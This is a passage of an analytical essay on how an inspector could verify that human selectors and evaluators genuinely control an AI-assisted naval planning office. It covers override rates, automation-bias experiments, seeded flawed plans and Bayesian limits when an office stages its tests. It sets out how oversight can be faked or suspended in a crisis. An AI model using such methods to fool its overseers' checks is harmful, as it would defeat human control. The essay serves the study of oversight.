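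The American remedy conflicts with Gubrud and Altmann's standard because it relies on more machine assessment. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven that let it re-examine the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also tightened its procedures for refreshing targets before a strike. These changes may well prevent another Minab, since software can compare thousands of old and new images that no staff has time to examine. But Maven still can't correct the military's main databases by itself, and a commander who waits for it to flag a problem depends on it more than before.

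Gubrud and Altmann wanted their standard to ensure that a person could be held responsible, while the changes to Maven are meant to reduce mistakes. An inspector who wants to know whether humans decide should use something closer to the standard, even if the office makes better decisions with the machine's help.

To test whether the selector has information independent of the summary, the inspector can plant an error in the summary and leave the correct figure in the ship's log. If the summary gives 14 days of fuel and the log gives 9, a selector who checks the log will notice. If she can't open the log, or has never asked to, she lacks independent information.

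### Why override rates mislead

An office that wants to prove its selectors are independent will probably quote an override rate, the share of decisions in which the human departs from the machine's recommendation. If the selectors adopt a plan for 45 requests, and for nine of those they choose a plan other than the evaluators' top-ranked one, the rate is 20%.

The override rate doesn't show whether the human selectors overrode the right plans. Suppose the top-ranked plan is bad for five of 100 requests. A selector who overrides exactly those five has an override rate of 5%, but so does one who overrides five at random and has a 77% chance of missing every bad plan.

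An override rate of zero is as ambiguous for a selector as for an evaluator, since the evaluators may have learned to rank first the plan she would have chosen. The office can also easily inflate the rate by ranking a foolish plan first for her to reject, or by counting a change to the hour of a strike as an override.

Overriding a machine isn't always an improvement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

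For comparison, Anthropic reported in 2026 that civilian users of its AI programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to run commands or change files. Most such requests are harmless, so the figure could reflect good judgment as well as inattention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seemed to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

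Stepping in only when something goes wrong may be sensible for software, where a user can usually undo a mistake. It also suits some of the planning office's work, such as moving fuel in small loads. It doesn't suit a missile strike, because the selector would step in too late.

Pairing flawed plans with sound ones, as in the tests of evaluators, gives a better measure, provided the evaluators have endorsed both. If selectors refuse 14 of 20 flawed plans (70%) and three of 20 sound ones (15%), the gap of 55 percentage points is evidence that they can tell the plans apart. An office could raise its override rate by telling selectors to refuse more plans, but that alone wouldn't widen the gap.

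### Experiments on following bad advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

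In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The result suggests that a short course on AI could make selectors more willing to follow the machine.

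Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, though, since the advice was sometimes right. The task was also hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

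The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. So even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, on a task where they could see the answer for themselves.

The experiment can't establish whether military training explains the difference. The cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They also got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the adjustment should account for some of that gap.

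The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI. The number of trials is about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted, so many people who "rejected" correct advice may have kept a first answer that already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

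Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but it should worry an inspector, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random and the description was therefore unrelated to whether the advice was right. A planning office could make its selectors more obedient by telling them that the evaluators had passed a demanding test.

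Neither experiment involved people who choose between war plans. Selectors have no guide to check a plan against, as participants did for wing shapes, and they usually have longer than ten seconds. The participants also gave an answer before they received advice, whereas a selector in the planning office sees the ranking first and may never form a view of her own. She may therefore defer more than the cadets did.

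The inspector can measure this by hiding the ranking for a random half of requests until the selector has recorded a choice. If the selector's choice matches the evaluators' favourite for 60% of requests when the ranking is hidden and 95% when it is visible, the ranking has changed her choice in at least 35% of cases. If the two figures are close, she and the evaluators may already agree, which is harmless if she has independent information. The office could also keep the practice permanently, since it takes little extra effort and leaves a record of her choice before she saw the ranking.

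### Why people miss rare flaws

Both experiments tested only whether people act on bad advice. A selector can also err by assuming a plan is sound because the evaluators raised no objection. That mistake becomes more likely as flawed plans become rarer.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Later experiments found that newly trained airport screeners miss rare targets too.

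Some of these misses are slips that people know they have made. In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity almost disappeared. The effect persisted in later experiments with harder, baggage-like images. A short delay before an adopted plan becomes an order would also let selectors change their minds, but it wouldn't help with flaws they never noticed.

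If one in 100 of the plans that reach the planning office's selectors has a dangerous flaw, they see 18 such plans a year, and at a 30% miss rate they would overlook five or six. Reading a plan is a different task from searching a picture, so the laboratory figure may not carry over. But the same pressures exist, because a selector who has found nothing wrong in 80 plans has little reason to read the next one closely. Better evaluators make this worse by removing most of the flawed plans that would have kept her alert.

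Airports deal with the problem by showing screeners threats more often. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, they see a message that the threat was fictional and that they were right to stop the bag. If they let the bag through, they see a message that they missed the threat. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners get practice and immediate feedback during ordinary work.

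### Inserting flawed plans

The planning office could add ten seeded plans a month to the 150 that its selectors already consider. Each seeded plan would either have passed the evaluators or carry a forged endorsement, because the aim is to test whether a human notices what the machine missed. The system would tell the selector that the plan was a test after she chooses and before any order leaves the office. At 3.2 hours each, the ten plans would take 32 hours a month, about 7% of the selectors' time.

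After six months the inspector would have 60 results. If the selectors caught 45 of them, the detection rate would be 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. For a single selector with 20 results, the margin would be about 19 points, so the inspector shouldn't rank the three selectors on six months of results.

The inspector could also vary the evaluators' endorsements, attaching warm praise to half of the flawed plans and a bare pass to the other half. If selectors caught 24 of the 30 plans without praise and 15 of the 30 with it, they would be letting the praise replace some of their own judgment.

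Adding ten flawed plans would raise the share of flawed plans from about 1% to about 7%, which should make selectors more alert. The test would therefore overstate how well they normally perform. If the office started the programme a week before the inspectors arrived and stopped when they left, the results would describe only that period. An agreement should require the programme to run all year, as such programmes do at airports, with inspectors choosing some of the added plans.

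Flaws of judgment are less clear-cut than a gun in a suitcase, and they are as hard to seed for selectors as for evaluators. Selectors might also learn to recognize seeded plans, as airport screeners can with test images when the library grows stale. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, not only the X-ray operator, but they are a reason to supplement inserted images with surprise tests the staff have never seen.

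A selector who knows that one in every few alarming plans is a test may carelessly approve a real one, expecting the system to stop it. The office should tell selectors that any plan they adopt could become an order, but make sure that an adopted test plan can't. If staff can't be certain of stopping an order based on a test plan, they should run the test only in exercises.

A selector who spots every wrong tide table may still approve a plan she thinks reckless because her commander wants it. The inspector can test for this in an exercise by telling half of the selectors that the commander favours a certain plan and telling the others nothing. If 70% of the uninformed selectors refuse the plan but only 20% of the informed ones do, many selectors are deferring to the commander instead of deciding for themselves. The pressure to defer is likely to be stronger in real operations, because nobody's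 promotion depends on an exercise.

### Refusing what a superior wants

The inspector should ask the office for a case in which a selector refused a plan that a superior wanted, and find out what happened to the plan and to the selector. If the office can't produce one, its commanders may want only sensible plans, or its selectors may fear the consequences of refusing.

Such refusals happen, even between generals. In June 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war, Russian troops reached the airfield at Pristina before NATO did. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, wanted to block the runway so that the Russians couldn't fly in reinforcements. Michael Jackson, the British general in charge of NATO troops in Kosovo, refused, telling Clark he wouldn't start a third world war for him, and the runway stayed open. Clark left his post early the following year, and Jackson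 became head of the British Army in 2003.

Jackson could refuse because he answered to London as well as to Clark, and London supported him. Few selectors have a second chain of command. Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles in 1973, had none. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him, although he had not refused any order. Ogarkov, who objected to the invasion of Afghanistan and then carried out his orders, remained chief of the General Staff until 1984.

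A single case may reflect one general's temper, so the inspector should also compare refusal rates. The planning office's selectors refuse every plan offered for 10% of requests (five in 50). Suppose the commander made a preference known for 40 requests over a year, and the selectors adopted the preferred plan every time. At their usual rate, the chance of no refusals in 40 requests would be only 1.5%. The plans the commander preferred might be better prepared than most, so the inspector should read some of them before concluding that the selectors were afraid.

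Promotion records are harder to use. If each of the three posts changes hands every two years, only nine to twelve people will have held one in any five-year period, which is too few for statistics. The inspector would do better to interview former selectors who have left the forces, and to find out who writes the current selectors' performance reports. A selector is in a weak position if the commander she may have to refuse writes her report. An office could protect her with a fixed term, a report by someone outside the commander's chain of command, and a rule that the commander learns of a refusal but not who made it.

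Punishment can also affect people who had no part in the original dispute. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the American military's target intelligence, assessed that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting Donald Trump. According to Cohen, the assessment outraged the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who later dismissed the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse. Kruse had delivered unwelcome findings rather than refused a plan, and the order of events doesn't prove that the assessment led to his dismissal.

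The agency had begun that assessment without being asked, because it normally did such reviews. By early July 2026, nobody had ordered the equivalent review after the Minab strike. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of the previous year. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with military AI is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. If an office reviews its own mistakes less often after a reviewer loses their post, an inspector should ask the remaining staff why.

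## Reaching a judgement when the display may be staged

Suppose the planning office has passed three tests. Its orders changed when the inspector reversed evaluators' verdicts, its selectors refused most of the flawed plans slipped in among the real ones, and their choices barely changed when the inspector hid the evaluators' ranking. The inspector judges that an office whose evaluators and selectors have real authority would be four times as likely to pass the first test as an office where they are only for show, three times as likely to pass the second, and twice as likely to pass the third.

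If the tests are independent, the inspector can multiply these likelihood ratios (4 × 3 × 2 = 24). Even prior odds then become 24 to 1 in favour of real authority, a probability of 96%.

The tests are independent if a decorative office that passes one is no more likely than other decorative offices to pass the next. This is unlikely to hold if the office knew inspectors were coming. If its commander has coached the selectors, told them which plans are tests and set up the demonstration software to obey the evaluators, the office will pass all three tests because of the same advance preparation.

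### How staging limits the evidence

Suppose 100 states have genuine structures and 100 have decorative ones, and assume for simplicity that the genuine ones always pass. If 30 of the decorative states can stage all three tests as well as a genuine state would pass them, all 30 pass too. The other 70 each have a one in 24 chance of passing all three, so about three pass. Of the 133 states that pass, 100 are genuine, so the inspector's confidence that a passing state is genuine rises only from 50% to 75%.

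More tests of the same kind hardly help, because they can remove only the three unprepared states. The 30 stagers go on passing, so belief can't rise above 100 out of 130, or 77%. In general, if a share *s* of decorative states can stage the tests, and the tests have a combined likelihood ratio *L* against the rest, the overall ratio is

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *L*)

With *s* = 0.3 and *L* = 24, this comes to about 3.04. However large *L* becomes, the result stays below 1 ÷ *s*, which is 3.33 here. From even odds, the limits are:

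| Decorative states able to stage the tests | Belief after the three passes | Limit with more tests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Close to 100% |
| 5% | 92% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 91% |
| 30% | 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 66% | 67% |

Staging limits only the good news. A failed test remains strong evidence of a decorative structure, since a competent stager would have passed.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police line-ups. Drawing on experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After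 the first few, each extra witness lowers it, because fair line-ups rarely produce such agreement.

In the planning office, belief levels off instead of falling, because the stagers pass exactly as often as genuine states. It would fall if they passed too often. Selectors who normally catch three flawed plans in four would catch 20 out of 20 only about once in 300 attempts, so a perfect score suggests that somebody told them which plans were tests, although the flaws may also have been too easy to spot.

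Software testers have the same difficulty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run without failures may mean the test generator never produces the inputs that cause them, or that the check for failures is broken. Assessors need other evidence to rule out these explanations.

### Evidence that is harder to stage

The inspector now traces a sample of ship movements back to their planning records. Suppose this test has a likelihood ratio of only 2, no better than the weakest of the first three, but the stagers are no better at passing it than other decorative states. It would remove half of the 33 decorative states still in the group, stagers included, and raise belief from 75% to 86%, which even a hundred more tests inside the office couldn't do.

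A state could stage this test too, but only by preparing a record for every secret voyage in advance. Evidence is also hard to stage if it dates from before anyone proposed an inspection, or comes from people the declaring state no longer controls, such as retired selectors living abroad.

Varied tests help for a related reason. If 30% of decorative states could stage each of the original three tests, but those that could stage one were no more likely to be able to stage the others, three passes would also bring belief to 86%, and further tests would keep raising it. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), on probability in forensic science, argues that ten weak, independent pieces of evidence can be worth more than one strong piece of the same nominal weight, because doubt about authenticity weakens the strong piece more. Baker and colleagues similarly look for six "largely independent" layers of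 verification for AI agreements, each of which could work alone.

The 30% is a guess, and probably too low for the states an inspector visits. A decorative state that can't stage the tests has good reason to keep inspectors out, so states that can stage them will make up a larger share of those that let inspectors in. Mittelsteadt advises assuming that a state with enough will and resources can deceive inspectors, though not every state would think it worth the effort.

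An inspector can take this suspicion too far. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study of arms control, reports that in the late 1950s Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy treated the lack of evidence of a large Soviet missile deployment as evidence that one was imminent. An inspector who explains every pass as staging has in effect assumed that everyone stages, so no test that a stager could pass will change their mind. The inspector should therefore estimate the share of stagers before the visit and write down which findings would lower that estimate.

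### Signs of staging

In four of the 50 planning records the inspector reads, an evaluator's criticism is dated later than the selector's choice. Someone may have added these criticisms to fill out the file. If this pattern is three times as common in decorative offices as in genuine ones, the inspector's belief that the office is genuine falls from 86% to 67%.

But the evaluator's clock may have been fast, or the staff may have added a summary for training. The chain of hashes in the sealed records doesn't depend on the clock, and it shows that all four criticisms came before the choices. The same machine also put the wrong time on dozens of routine fuel plans. The late times therefore no longer count against the office, and belief returns to 86%.

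A selector who can't explain why she refused a plan may have been following instructions. She may also have forgotten, since she reads 50 plans a month, or be nervous about discussing military judgement with a foreign officer. Experienced people often recognise a bad plan before they can say what is wrong with it. The inspector can give her altered versions of the plan instead of pressing her for reasons. If she refused the original because the escorts came too close to the patrol, she should be more willing to adopt versions that keep them farther apart. A selector who had only memorised which plan to refuse would have no basis for judging the new versions.

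The office may also behave differently when inspectors arrive. Suppose its selectors usually refuse every plan for 10% of requests, but for 25% during visits. The increase could be innocent, since people tend to work more carefully when watched and a considerate host may schedule less work that week. The inspector should find out what happens to the refused plans. If they are issued as orders a few days after the delegation leaves, the refusals were for show.

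Close observation can also distort the observer's judgement. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not the other. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less, apparently because that worker might have been working only because they were being watched. An inspector who visits every week could become more suspicious of an honest office for the same reason.

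### When a crisis suspends the structure

The office's written rules let the regional commander issue orders without the evaluators or selectors whenever "delay would endanger forces". The office could use this exception to bypass them whenever a decision matters. But a real navy would also need the exception, because it can't wait three hours for a selector while a missile approaches. Most genuine offices will have a similar rule, so finding one hardly changes the probability that the structure is for show.

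The rule does limit what the inspector's other findings show about a crisis. Even if the evaluators and selectors really decide in peacetime, the commander may dismiss them in the first hour of a crisis, when the rival most needs to know who is deciding. If the inspector thinks a commander with a genuine structure would keep it running in only half of all crises, the 86% falls to 43% for orders given in a crisis.

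American policy on autonomous weapons contains a similar exception. Under a Pentagon directive, three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

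In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did. Similarly, if an inspector finds no record of the selectors ever considering a missile strike, the question may never have come up, or the commander may have suspended the structure each time it did.

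Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify the defence committees of a waiver and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The ferry operation lasts only two weeks, so a notice on this timetable could arrive after it had ended, though 30 days may be quick enough for a weapons programme.

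The rules may also change between visits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Yearly review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but an accurate description of the rules may soon be out of date. Some Democrats in Congress worry that the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

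An inspector should ask who can suspend the structure, for how long, and who reviews the decision afterwards. A commander who can suspend the selectors on his own judgement can escape them whenever they are inconvenient. The inspector should also ask about past suspensions. Three in five years, each lasting a few hours, would look like responses to emergencies, but one that lasted four months would suggest that the commander normally works without the structure. If he has never suspended it, an unannounced crisis exercise could at least show whether the staff know how to keep the roles working under pressure.

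The two states could also agree that the declaring state will tell the rival as soon as it suspends the structure, but a hostile state would stay silent, and an honest one might hesitate to send a message that could put the rival's forces on alert. Narrowing the rule is probably better. For example, the commander could be allowed to shoot down an incoming missile or withdraw ships without the selectors, but not to fire first. The rival would then have less to fear from a suspension, and less reason to suspend its own human checks in response.

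### What each mistake would cost

The inspecting state must decide how to act on an uncertain finding. Suppose its coastal missile batteries fire automatically at approaching ships because it fears that the other side's machines could attack within minutes. It is now considering whether the batteries should wait for a human order. If it trusts a decorative structure, it may lose the batteries before anyone gives the order. The batteries will stay automatic if it rejects a genuine structure, and they may start a war over a false alarm. Rejection would also give the declaring state less reason to keep real selectors, because it would have gained nothing by showing them.

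Let *p* be the probability that the structure is genuine. The expected cost of trusting it is (1 − *p*) times the cost of wrong trust, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *p* times the cost of wrong rejection. Trusting is therefore better when *p* is higher than

cost of wrong trust ÷ (cost of wrong trust + cost of wrong rejection)

If wrong trust would do three times as much harm as wrong rejection, the threshold is 75%. Dismantling the batteries would be much harder to undo, and if the ratio were 19 to 1, the threshold would be 95%. Agreeing to telephone before responding to an incident risks little. If wrongly refusing to call would do twice as much harm as wrongly calling, the threshold is only 33%, so the same inspection can justify agreeing to call without justifying dismantling the batteries.

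The three original tests brought belief to just over 75%, which would barely justify making the batteries wait. If 35% of decorative states could stage the tests instead of 30%, belief would be 73% and waiting would no longer be justified. A decision this important shouldn't depend on such a small change in a guess.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely. SIPRI notes a similar problem with nuclear test bans. A worried government might demand a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, though a 30% chance might be enough to deter one. SIPRI concludes that the right figure depends on how hostile the two sides are and what a successful violation would achieve.

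### Detection in time to respond

Paul Nitze described the standard for verification as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. That standard had guided American and Soviet negotiators since the 1970s, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). After almost 40 years of arms control, SIPRI concluded that no other standard could sustain a workable system.

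Much depends on what counts as "significant". In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so the United States did not need to respond militarily. But the violation raised legitimate questions about whether Moscow was keeping its other promises. Similarly, a decorative evaluator of repair schedules threatens nobody, but an inspector who finds one should trust the evaluators of naval plans less.

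Timing is more difficult for a planning office. A radar takes years to build, but a commander can suspend the selectors in a minute, and no programme of visits would catch that in time. But the inspecting state mainly needs warning of an attack, and an attack still requires ships, fuel and crews. If a large attack would take three days of visible preparation, and the batteries could return to automatic fire within an hour, mistaken trust would do much less harm. If that harm were halved, the threshold for making the batteries wait would fall from 75% to 60%. If the attack could come from missiles already in place, the inspecting state would get no such warning and should keep the 75% threshold.

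### Accepting, asking for more, or setting the display aside

Accepting a display means taking each step whose threshold the evidence has passed, while continuing to inspect. An acceptance should have an expiry date and list the changes that would end it early, such as a new evaluator or a wider crisis rule.

Asking for more access makes sense when belief is close to a threshold and obtainable evidence could move it across. The request should name that evidence, since an open-ended demand looks like spying. If clarification and a focused investigation don't settle a doubt, Baker and colleagues suggest more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a pause in the suspect activity. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't carry out a serious violation as a series of ambiguous ones. During a dispute, a government might agree to keep armed ships in port for a few days while inspectors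 look into a missing record, even though it can't pause its navy's planning.

The two states would need somewhere to discuss such doubts. Podvig and Woolf describe the standing commissions that American and Russian officials used for this. The commissions settled many technical disputes when both governments wanted to, but that system has since weakened. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, points out that New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It also found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had no oversight. A working paper from Deep Cuts, an arms control project, calls effective response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, so the two states should agree on responses before the first visit.

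More access is not always better. SIPRI warns that a system built to catch every violation will produce so many ambiguities that it undermines the confidence it was meant to build. The inspector should stop asking once no likely answer would change what the inspecting state does.

A display is uninformative if a decorative office could have produced it as easily as a genuine one, for example because the declaring state chose every test and record. The inspector should then return to the belief held before the visit, which here is even odds that the office is genuine, and should not conclude that it is decorative. The inspecting state should keep its existing precautions, offer nothing in return for the display, and tell the declaring state privately what evidence it would accept.

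For the planning office, the inspector can accept the structure in ordinary times, because belief of 86% is above the 75% needed to make the batteries wait for a human order. Belief for a crisis is only 43%, so the batteries would return to automatic fire as soon as one began. The inspector should therefore ask for a narrower crisis rule and an unannounced exercise. If the declaring state refuses both, the inspecting state should disregard the display when it plans for a crisis. If the declaring state agrees, and the exercise persuades the inspector that in 95% of crises a genuine structure would keep control over any decision to fire first, belief for a crisis rises to 82% and the batteries can wait for a human order in a crisis too.
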